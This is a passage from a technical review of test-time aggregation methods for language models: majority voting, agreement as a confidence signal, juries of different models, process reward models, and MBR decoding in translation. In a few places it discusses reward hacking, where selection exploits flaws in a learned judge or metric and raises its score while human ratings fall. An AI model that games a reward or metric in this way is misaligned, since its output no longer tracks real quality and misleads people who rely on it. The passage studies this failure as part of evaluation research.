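The third row makes voting look more harmful than it is, because it counts a question on which accuracy drops from 2% to zero the same as one on which it drops by 47 points. Voting lowers accuracy whenever the right answer appears among the samples but is not the most common. This must happen on many questions for a model that still gets 63% of them wrong after voting. Llama-3-8B was also barely better than guessing, which would give 25%. A stronger model would have the same problem on fewer questions, as Phi-4-reasoning did on the contest problems.

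### Reading the margin as confidence

A large margin is good evidence that more samples from the same prompt would give the same winner, but much weaker evidence that the winner is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per vote. When GPT-4.1 answered GPQA-Diamond questions without being asked to reason step by step, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the votes. The winning answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement votes, barely below the 52% error rate across all votes.

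The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, did better. Its winning answer was wrong in 42% of all votes but in only 28% of those with at least 80% agreement. Across the models, tests and prompts, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive but never above 0.6, where 1 would mean agreement orders the votes perfectly. Ding also ran a small check on newer models, with 10 samples for each of 48 questions. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate all these error rates.

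Some of the agreement in multiple-choice tests comes from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and checked whether the vote still chose the same content. It did on 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions the true drop could be much smaller. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. If every sample shows the options in the same order, a preference for one position can skew the vote, as any other shared error can. Shuffling the options between samples and counting votes by content would at least expose this preference.

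Agreement is more useful for saving samples. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus appeared used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B. A rule that stopped after eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took a full vote, reached 36.8% accuracy with about 40 samples per question, compared with 36.9% with 64. Stopping early barely changes accuracy because the remaining samples would usually have confirmed the same answer, right or wrong.

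In the same experiments, the model's certainty about its final answer didn't identify the right samples either. Among samples for the same question, the right ones were no more likely than the wrong ones to show high certainty. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen2.5-7B typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next-best option. The reasoning has apparently already determined the answer by the time the model chooses a letter.

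Mistakes are hardest to notice when every sample agrees on them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it at temperature zero and repeats it, possibly in other words, in all 15 further samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, and no vote among the samples can correct them.

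Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since unanimous samples get the lowest possible suspicion score. Detectors trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, but they need labeled examples. A second model may also help, because when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

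### Why wrong answers agree

Strong agreement on a wrong answer could have two causes. The model may have a stable preference for that answer, so that independent samples keep producing it. Or the samples within one vote may be correlated, so that they agree more than independent samples would. Drawing more samples from the same prompt can't correct a stable preference, but agreement caused by correlation might disappear in a fresh set of samples.

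Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement a stable preference can explain. They reanalyzed Ding's data for the GPT-4.1 models and collected new samples from five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They call each set of samples for a question a run, and measure agreement in runs where the vote went wrong with the index

Γ = (average vote share of the wrong winners) / [(1 − p)/(C − 1)]

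Here p is the accuracy of a single sample and C is the number of possible answers, so the denominator is the share each wrong answer would get if errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, that share is 17.5%. When a wrong answer won, it took about 87% of the vote on average, which gives an index of 4.94.

Next, they simulated what a stable preference would produce. For each wrong run, they measured how often each answer appeared in the other runs of the same question. They then drew independent votes with those frequencies, kept the simulated runs in which a wrong answer won, and computed the index again. They define coverage as the simulated index divided by the real one, which is the proportion of the agreement that the preference reproduces. If wrong winners take 75% of the vote in real runs and 60% in simulated ones, coverage is 0.8.

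| Models | Sampling | Coverage on GPQA-Diamond | Coverage on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 50 samples per run, prompts by many participants | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | 32 samples per run, one fixed procedure | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

For the open-weight models, a stable preference reproduces essentially all of the agreement. The values slightly above 1 come from estimating each preference from only three other runs. When Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data from a known preference, the same method overshot by about as much.

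The lower coverage for GPT-4.1 could come from the models or from the way people sampled them. All the GPT-4.1 data came from participants who wrote their own prompts, while all the open-weight data came from the fixed procedure. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. Accuracy alone doesn't account for the gap, since Qwen3.5-122B had a coverage of 1.04 on AIME with 22% of its samples correct, an accuracy within the range of the GPT-4.1 models.

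Differences between prompts could lower coverage without any unusual link between samples. Suppose half the participants' prompts lead the model to give the answer 12 in 90% of samples, and the other half lead it to give 15 just as often. Every run then shows 90% agreement, but runs simulated from the pooled frequencies show far less, because each answer makes up only 45% of the pool. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary from run to run, their simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the agreement observed on AIME. Variation between runs is therefore more than enough to explain the gap, but because this version overshoots, it doesn't fit the data well either.

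Other results in the same data also point to unstable preferences. For GPT-4.1-mini, the winning answer changed between paired runs on 40% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 82% of AIME questions, even though each run had 50 samples. So a vote with one prompt can produce a clear winner that still depends on the wording. A developer who has already drawn 50 samples with one prompt would probably do better to draw the next 50 with a differently worded version of the question.

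Agreement on a wrong answer is still harmful when coverage is high, because it means the model reliably prefers that answer. Majority voting can't show whether the cause is a common misconception, a tempting wrong option or an exploit learned in training.

### Voting against a process reward model

Voting ignores the judge's scores, so it is the better choice only when the judge's errors would reduce accuracy more than its useful information would improve it. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. Their judges were process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Five language models each wrote 112 solutions per problem, and both methods chose from the same solutions. The table shows the percentage of 300 test problems answered correctly, with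 the averages covering all five language models.

| Selection method | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.3 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| Best-of-N, Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 33.0 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| Best-of-N, Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 32.7 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| Best-of-N, Llama3.1-DS-8B | 27.0 | 62.3 | 50.1 |
| Best-of-N, Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 38.3 | 63.3 | 54.2 |
| Best-of-N, Qwen-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 67.3 | 59.1 |

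On average, voting beats three of the five judges by 3 to 5 points and loses to the other two by about 1 point and 6 points. The result depends heavily on the model that writes the solutions. Four of the five judges do better than voting for Mistral-7B, whose most common answer is usually wrong, but only one does for Qwen2.5-7B, whose most common answer is usually right. A one-point gap is three problems, so the smallest differences mean little.

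With 32 solutions per problem on a different set of mathematics problems, voting beat only one of the same five judges. This fits the idea that best-of-N does more harm as the number of candidates grows, but the change of problems could also explain it. The experiment with 112 solutions also doesn't show why the judges lost. They may have overrated solutions with particular flaws, or been too noisy to pick one solution from so many.

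Voting did worse outside mathematics. On questions from 11 subject categories, with 16 answers each from Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-N with a judge trained for several subjects scored 57.0% and voting scored 54.6%. Most of the gap came from law, history and philosophy, while voting was slightly ahead in health and engineering. In the main mathematics comparison, weighting votes by the judge's score beat plain voting on average with all five judges.

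## Taking votes from several different models

When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples from it won't correct the vote. A second model may not make the same mistake, as Tan and colleagues found with Qwen and Llama. A developer can therefore ask several models once each, without showing them one another's responses, and count their final answers.

The same approach might protect against an exploit that one model learned in training, as long as most of the other models did not learn it. Models from one developer, or trained against the same judge, could easily share an exploit. The studies below measure ordinary mistakes rather than trained exploits, so they test this idea only indirectly.

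### Why extra voters stop helping

Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every model is right with probability p, a single vote has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two models' votes, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. The sum of N votes has N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ · p(1 − p). Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average vote:

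p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

As N grows, this approaches p(1 − p)ρ, which is zero only if ρ is zero. The table shows the variance for models that are right 70% of the time.

| Voters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.106 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.042 | 0.105 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three voters achieve two thirds of the reduction in variance that an unlimited number would. The effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), is the number of independent voters that would give the same variance as N voters with correlation ρ. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel reduces variance more than two independent voters would.

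Real panels come close to this limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. On the same kind of task, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds that 32 models are worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

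The correlation between pairs of models does not fully determine how often a majority vote is right, so a developer has to measure the vote's accuracy directly. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. If the number of wrong models is always one or three, with all four possible patterns equally common, the majority is right 75% of the time. If the number is always zero or two, the majority is right only 25% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) similarly proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them are wrong at once.

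### Liu's jury

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used a panel of models to choose among candidate solutions. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once. The panel returned the candidate whose answer matched the most panel members, with ties going to the answer that was more common among the 12 candidates. Every method chose from the same candidates, so differences in accuracy came only from selection.

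Liu compared the jury with a majority vote over the 12 candidates and with four trained judges. Two of the judges were process reward models. The third, AceMath, scored whole solutions, and the fourth, ThinkPRM, wrote out a check of each step. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly, and the last row shows the result of always choosing a correct candidate when one existed.

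| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME-2024 | AIME-2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the candidates | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Jury | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Perfect selection | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

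On AIME-2024 the jury was right on 17 of 30 problems and the majority vote on 11. No selection method could have scored higher than the jury, because the other 13 problems had no correct candidate. The difference is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001 in a test that compares the two methods problem by problem), but 30 problems give only a rough idea of its size. The 95% interval for each score extends about 17 percentage points in either direction. The evidence is firmer on a set of 674 olympiad problems, where accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6%. The gain on GPQA was five questions out of 198, which could easily be chance.

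The jury did at least as well as every trained judge on all four tests, though its one-point lead over AceMath on MATH-500 and its lead over the larger Qwen judge on GPQA are within the noise. Three of the four judges did worse than the plain majority vote on MATH-500, and all four did worse than it on GPQA, a science test outside their training in mathematics. Liu's experiment doesn't show what misled the judges, so we can't tell how much of their loss came from reward hacking.

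The jury's advantage requires three extra solutions from large models for each problem, while a trained judge only has to score solutions that already exist.

### The chance that every member makes the same mistake

If all members agree on a wrong answer, voting cannot reveal the error. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens from four quantities: the average accuracy a, the error correlation ρ, the number of models M, and the rate of shared misconception s. Here s is the probability that a model, when it is wrong, gives the wrong answer that the other models also tend to give.

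The derivation assumes that questions differ in difficulty. Every model has the same probability p of answering a given question correctly, and p varies across questions according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean a, and its spread depends on a parameter k. Liu sets k = 1/ρ − 1 so that the models' errors have correlation ρ.

The first model is wrong with probability 1 − a. Its error is evidence that the question is hard, so the second model is more likely to be wrong too. After j models have been wrong, the next is wrong with probability

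((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)

Multiplying these probabilities for j = 0 to M − 1 gives the chance that all M models are wrong. They all give the shared wrong answer with probability s^M, so

chance of a unanimous error = s^M · Πⱼ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)

where Π means the product over j.

For three models with an accuracy of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5, k is 1. The three probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.77, and multiplying them shows that all three models are wrong on 15% of questions. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 2.7%. The chance of a unanimous error is 0.3³ × 0.15, or 0.4%, when s is 0.3, and 0.9³ × 0.15, or 10.9%, when s is 0.9.

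The same assumptions give the other possible outcomes of the vote.

| Outcome for three models | s = 0.3 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two give the right answer | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| At least two give the same wrong answer | 4.5% | 25.6% |
| No two agree | 24.1% | 3.0% |

The models are wrong equally often in both columns, but they agree on a wrong answer more often when s is 0.9. When s is 0.3, most failures show up as disagreement, and a system can respond by asking a person or another model. A unanimous answer is right 99% of the time when s is 0.3, compared with 83% when s is 0.9.

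If only one wrong answer is possible, s is 1, and a majority vote of three models is right 71.4% of the time. Even with an unlimited number of such models, the vote would be right only 73% of the time, because on some questions most of them are wrong. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit from a different statistical model of correlated errors.

Liu measured unanimous errors with all four models answering directly. They occurred on none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options. For MMLU-Pro the formula above predicts 41%, because it assumes that all the shared errors are on one wrong answer. Allowing several popular wrong answers lowers the prediction to 15.5%.

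The related formula overestimated the vote's accuracy on the hardest problems. It predicted 76% for AIME-2024 and 53% for AIME-2025, but the panel scored 70% and 43%. This may be because the formula counts every tie as correct. With only 30 problems in each set, the gaps could also be due to chance.

The GPQA panel was unanimous on 26 questions, and the grading program marked six of those answers wrong. Liu found that two of the six were right but in an unexpected format. In the other four cases, the models shared a convention or an assumption. For one question, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. The grading program also determined which answers matched, so it may have counted some equivalent answers as different votes.

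### Independence or stronger members?

Some of the jury's gain on AIME-2024 probably comes from panel members that are better at mathematics than Qwen3-235B, though combining models that make different mistakes could also contribute. With 12 samples of its own, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3% by majority vote, compared with 36.7% for Qwen3-235B. When all four models answered directly, their vote scored 70%. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

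To separate the two explanations, Liu compared two voting methods, matching the average accuracy of the voters. The first method voted over repeated samples from a single model, and Liu averaged its results over all four models. The second voted over as many different models as the first had samples, and Liu averaged its results over every possible panel. On AIME-2024, voting over different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher than voting over samples from one model, a difference of four to five problems. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

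Liu attributes the AIME-2024 gain to less correlated errors. The correlation did fall most there, from 0.76 within one model to 0.41 across models, compared with 0.67 to 0.56 on AIME-2025. But matching the average does not fully remove the effect of strong members. Suppose three models solve the same 80% of problems and a fourth solves 20%. Voting within each model gives an average of 65%. Any panel of three different models includes at least two of the strong ones and scores 80%, a gain of 15 points even though the strong models make identical mistakes. The gain nearly vanished on AIME-2025 and GPQA, where Liu describes the models as about equally strong, so unequal strength may explain much of the AIME-2024 result.

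Chen ran a stricter comparison of three samples from the best single model against one sample each from three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed panel scored 2.7 points higher on average. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, its lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. A few points is therefore a more realistic estimate of the gain from independence alone than the 20 points in Liu's main comparison.

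### When models share their mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, whereas picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

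In Liu's formula, 60% agreement between pairs corresponds to a shared misconception rate of about 0.77. Three models with an accuracy of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5 would then all give the same wrong answer to about 7% of questions.

More accurate models also tend to make more similar errors. On Helm, agreement on errors was about 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On HuggingFace, sharing a company or a base architecture mattered more, adding 7 to 8 points each. This may be because better models err mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because two models that both give the right answer would be counted as agreeing on an error when the key is wrong.

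The newest models are better individually, but a panel of them may gain less from voting than a panel of older models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, lower than the 0.905 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

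At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models' combined knowledge includes the answer. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, 15 models choosing independently at random would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that greater reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not consensus. That advice suits a developer who knows which model is best. But the vote scored almost 10 points above the models' average and beat 11 of the 15, so voting was better than picking a model at random.

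In other studies too, a vote among several models often does worse than the best of those models alone. In the test behind the programming result below, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs.

| Task | Voters | Vote | Best member | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | Manrique and colleagues |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | Kohli |
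| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | Kohli |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 4 | 90.9% | 93.3% | Liu |

A vote of three models improves on the best member's answer only when that member is wrong and the other two are right, and it does harm in the reverse case. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, counted both cases for every possible three-model panel from pools of 20 to 30 models and found that the vote did harm 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as it helped. The vote beat the best member in 10% of panels on MMLU-Pro, 5% on a test of common misconceptions, and under 1% on questions that required combining several documents.

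These results don't contradict Liu's, because the comparisons differ. Liu's main experiment compares selection by a panel with selection by repeated samples from one of its weaker members, while the others compare the panel with its strongest member. Liu also acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

The answer format also affects how often models agree on a wrong answer. An AIME answer can be any of 1,000 integers, so unrelated mistakes rarely coincide. A legal question with four options has only three wrong answers, and models may be especially drawn to one of them. However, removing the options can leave no correct answer to vote for. When Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions in both forms, at least one model was right on every question with options, but every model was wrong on ten questions without them.

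When only a minority of answers are right, a system needs something other than the vote count to find them. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate model compares the lines of reasoning at the point where they diverge. This method scored about 3.2 points higher than majority voting on average, but it brings back a learned judge whose mistakes might be exploited.

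### Choosing a panel

Developers should choose models for accuracy first. They can test each available model on a few hundred questions from the intended task and drop the models that score well below the best. Selecting for disagreement first tends to pick weak models. In Kim's data, one common diversity score, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the average error rate.

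Among models of similar accuracy, the best ones to combine are those that rarely give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares panels chosen for diversity with other panels of equal capability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. Most gains were small. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the diverse panels gave 0.9 fewer wrong answers and 0.9 more right answers per 100 questions.

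Choosing models from different developers is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors contained models from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests 21 judges on product data, finds a clearer benefit, with an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Those 21 judges provided only 2.6 effective votes, but together they beat every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even if its effective number of votes is low.

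Different prompts are a weaker substitute for different models. *SynthAVE* finds that adding a new prompt helps much less than adding a new model family. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving one model's voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not help in competition mathematics. Rewording a prompt can still show that a winning answer depends on the wording, even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

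Three to five models usually capture most of the benefit. In Kohli's study, five models provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine. A developer can reduce the number of calls further by querying two models first and adding two others only if the first two disagree. With Liu's panel, this was as accurate as always querying all four, and it averaged 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME-2024. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy made little difference in either study.

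The developer should compare the panel with the best single model on questions that weren't used to choose either. Choosing the best model and measuring it on the same questions overstates its performance, which is another case of the winner's curse. When Kim chose the best model on half the questions and tested it on the other half, the share of three-model panels that beat it on MMLU-Pro rose from 10% to 16%. The single model usually still did better, and it needs only one call per question.

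## Choosing the measure of agreement for free text

Free-text outputs rarely match exactly, so selecting among them by agreement requires choosing a utility function for MBR decoding. Errors that the function misses don't lower a candidate's score, and if the function is itself a trained model, selection can exploit its mistakes.

### What each measure compares

Word-overlap measures are the oldest and need the least compute. BLEU computes the share of a candidate's words that also appear in the reference, and does the same for its sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalizes short candidates. ROUGE, common in summarization, also counts shared words or sequences. chrF counts shared sequences of characters, which gives partial credit to related forms such as "depart" and "departs".

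Word overlap is a poor measure of shared meaning. If the reference is "The last ferry leaves tonight at nine", changing "nine" to "ten" gives the wrong time but keeps most of the word sequences, so the BLEU score is 0.81. Changing "leaves" to "departs" preserves the meaning, but the score is zero because the verb is the fourth of seven words, so no four-word sequence matches. A common smoothing method raises the zero to about 0.50, still far below the score for the wrong time.

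Embedding measures compare lists of numbers (vectors) that a neural network computes from the text. BERTScore and YiSi give each word a vector that depends on its context, then match similar words across the two texts. A dense embedder represents a whole text by one vector, and the utility is how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Replacing a word with a synonym lowers these scores only slightly, but so may getting a detail wrong in an otherwise similar text.

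COMET, BLEURT and Google's MetricX are neural networks trained to predict how people rate translations. BLEURT compares a candidate with a reference, and the standard version of COMET also uses the source sentence. Such a metric can learn that giving the wrong hour is worse than using a synonym, but only if its training data includes enough such errors with suitably low ratings.

A language model can also compare the outputs, though this takes the most compute of all the options. It can read the user's request, follow a grading rubric and explain its score, so it suits tasks for which no trained metric exists.

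### Biases that pass from the measure to the output

In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested whether MBR decoding fixes known faults of beam search, the usual way to search for a highly probable translation. They drew up to 100 samples per sentence and used variants of BLEU, chrF and METEOR as the utility.

Output length depended on the utility. For German to French, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and random samples 20.0. Translations selected with a version of chrF that emphasizes precision (the share of the candidate's text that appears in the reference) averaged 18.0 tokens. Those selected with a version that emphasizes recall (the share of the reference that the candidate covers) averaged 20.9. A short candidate can achieve high precision by omitting doubtful text, while a long one covers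 more of the reference. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel this length bias by computing each utility in both directions and taking the harmonic mean, but the selected translations were still too short, averaging 19.4 tokens.

MBR decoding also overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it matches few pseudo-references. An overlap measure therefore lowers a candidate's score about as much for an unusual but correct word as for a mistake.

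The same preference for typical outputs made MBR decoding more robust to bad training data. Müller and Sennrich replaced some of the target sentences in the training data with untranslated copies of the source. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search returned copies for around half of the test sentences, while MBR decoding did so for fewer than 10%. For Arabic to German, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data. Like the empty strings that Eikema and Aziz found, a copy can be the most probable output without being the one MBR decoding selects. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the setting is artificial, since developers can easily filter out copies.

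MBR decoding also returned fewer hallucinations (fluent text unrelated to the source) when a model trained on medical texts translated other kinds of text. It scored higher than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains. On familiar text it came close to beam search but did not beat it, so the benefit of MBR decoding with overlap measures was mainly protection from rare failures.

### Human raters and a trained utility

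In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) asked whether a trained metric would also improve ordinary translations. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from an English–German system and used each of several utilities to select one. Professional translators then marked the errors, giving 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation, so lower scores are better.

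| Selection method | Error score, English to German | Error score, German to English | BLEU score, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 | 34.7 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 | 34.2 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.30 | 29.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 25.4 |

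For English to German, translations selected with either version of BLEURT had significantly fewer errors than those from beam search, but their BLEU scores were 5 to 9 points lower. A drop in BLEU therefore does not by itself show that selection has exploited the utility. The BLEURT selections used less common wording, which a single human reference is unlikely to contain. The overlap utilities mostly selected translations close to those from beam search. For German to English, there were few errors to remove, and the differences were small.

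BLEURT's advantage depended on the translation model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English-to-German experiment with a model about a quarter of the size. With this smaller model, MBR decoding with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but professional ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55, which is reward hacking within a consensus method. With the larger model, the ratings had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's samples were too poor to replace human references. BLEURT may also have been less reliable on poor candidates.

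They also ran best-of-N on the larger model's samples, using two quality estimation metrics, which score a translation from the source text alone. The translations COMET-QE-20 selected scored 60.6 on that metric, compared with 36.0 for beam search, but their professional rating was lower, at 4.05 compared with 4.47. With COMET-QE-21, the rating fell to 3.44. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source, and MBR decoding tends to reject such outliers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because BLEURT and the COMET-QE metrics were also trained differently.

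### Wrong numbers and misspelled names

In one German sentence, a musician named Green left a band in 1970. MBR decoding with COMET selected a translation that gave the year as 1980, although most of the samples had the correct year. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found this error in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* by comparing the translations selected from the same 100 samples using COMET and chrF++, a variant of chrF.

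They then checked the numbers in about 1,000 test sentences in each direction between English and German. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU as the utility and 4.6% with chrF++, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for two versions of COMET. BLEU probably does well because good translations vary in wording but nearly all contain the same digits. A candidate with the wrong year misses a match with almost every pseudo-reference.

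To measure how much COMET penalizes particular errors, Amrhein and Sennrich kept the 100 pseudo-references fixed, made one edit to a human translation and recorded the change in its average utility. The table shows some results for the version with fewer number errors.

| Change to the translation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number replaced | −0.024 | −0.011 |
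| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| One letter of a name replaced | −0.056 | −0.064 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| One letter of an ordinary noun replaced | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| Ordinary noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Unrelated sentence in its place | −1.277 | −1.560 |

COMET penalized a misspelled noun at least 11 times as heavily as a wrong digit. A wrong digit still lowered the score, consistent with an earlier evaluation in which COMET usually ranked a correct translation above the same translation with numbers swapped. But real candidates also differ in wording, and replacing the translation with a second human translation changed the score by 0.111 on average, up or down. If such shifts are normally distributed around zero, a translation with one wrong digit would outscore a correct one with different wording more than 40% of the time.

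Poor pseudo-references explain only part of this. When Amrhein and Sennrich used two human translations as references and inserted the errors into beam search output, all the penalties grew, but the penalty for errors in numbers was still only about a fifth of the penalty for errors in ordinary nouns.

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET after adding about 61,000 examples with inserted errors and lowered ratings to its 640,000 original ones. The retrained metric selected fewer wrong numbers but still did worse than BLEU in both directions. They suspect that COMET's underlying language model represents different numbers, and different rare names, in very similar ways, and that later training can't easily undo this. Their experiments cover one language pair and versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021, so a developer using a newer metric would need to test it.

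### Does a larger search make overfitting worse?

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) use "metric overfitting" for cases where selection raises the utility's own score at the expense of other metrics. They translated 2,037 English sentences into German with M2M100, a model with 418 million parameters, and selected from 256 candidates per sentence. They used each of five metrics in turn as the utility, with 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references.

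With COMET as the utility and 256 pseudo-references, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points over a baseline without MBR decoding, while BLEU fell by 0.5. The other four metrics also rose: BLEURT by 3.3 points, chrF by 0.5, BERTScore by 0.9, and COMETKiwi, a quality estimation metric related to COMET, by 4.9. With BLEURT as the utility, BLEURT rose by 7.4 points and BLEU fell by 1.4. Each utility raised its own score more than overlap or general quality would seem to justify, but smaller gains on other metrics don't show harm. Given what Freitag and colleagues found, a half-point loss of BLEU is weak evidence that the translations got worse. The rise in COMETKiwi is also weak evidence of improvement, because related metrics may share the same errors.

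The main results of Soetedjo and colleagues don't support their argument that expanding the search makes overfitting worse by giving the method "greater opportunities to exploit the mathematical quirks of the utility metric." They rescaled each off-target metric (any metric other than the utility) to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averaged them. The baseline scored 0.02 on this average.

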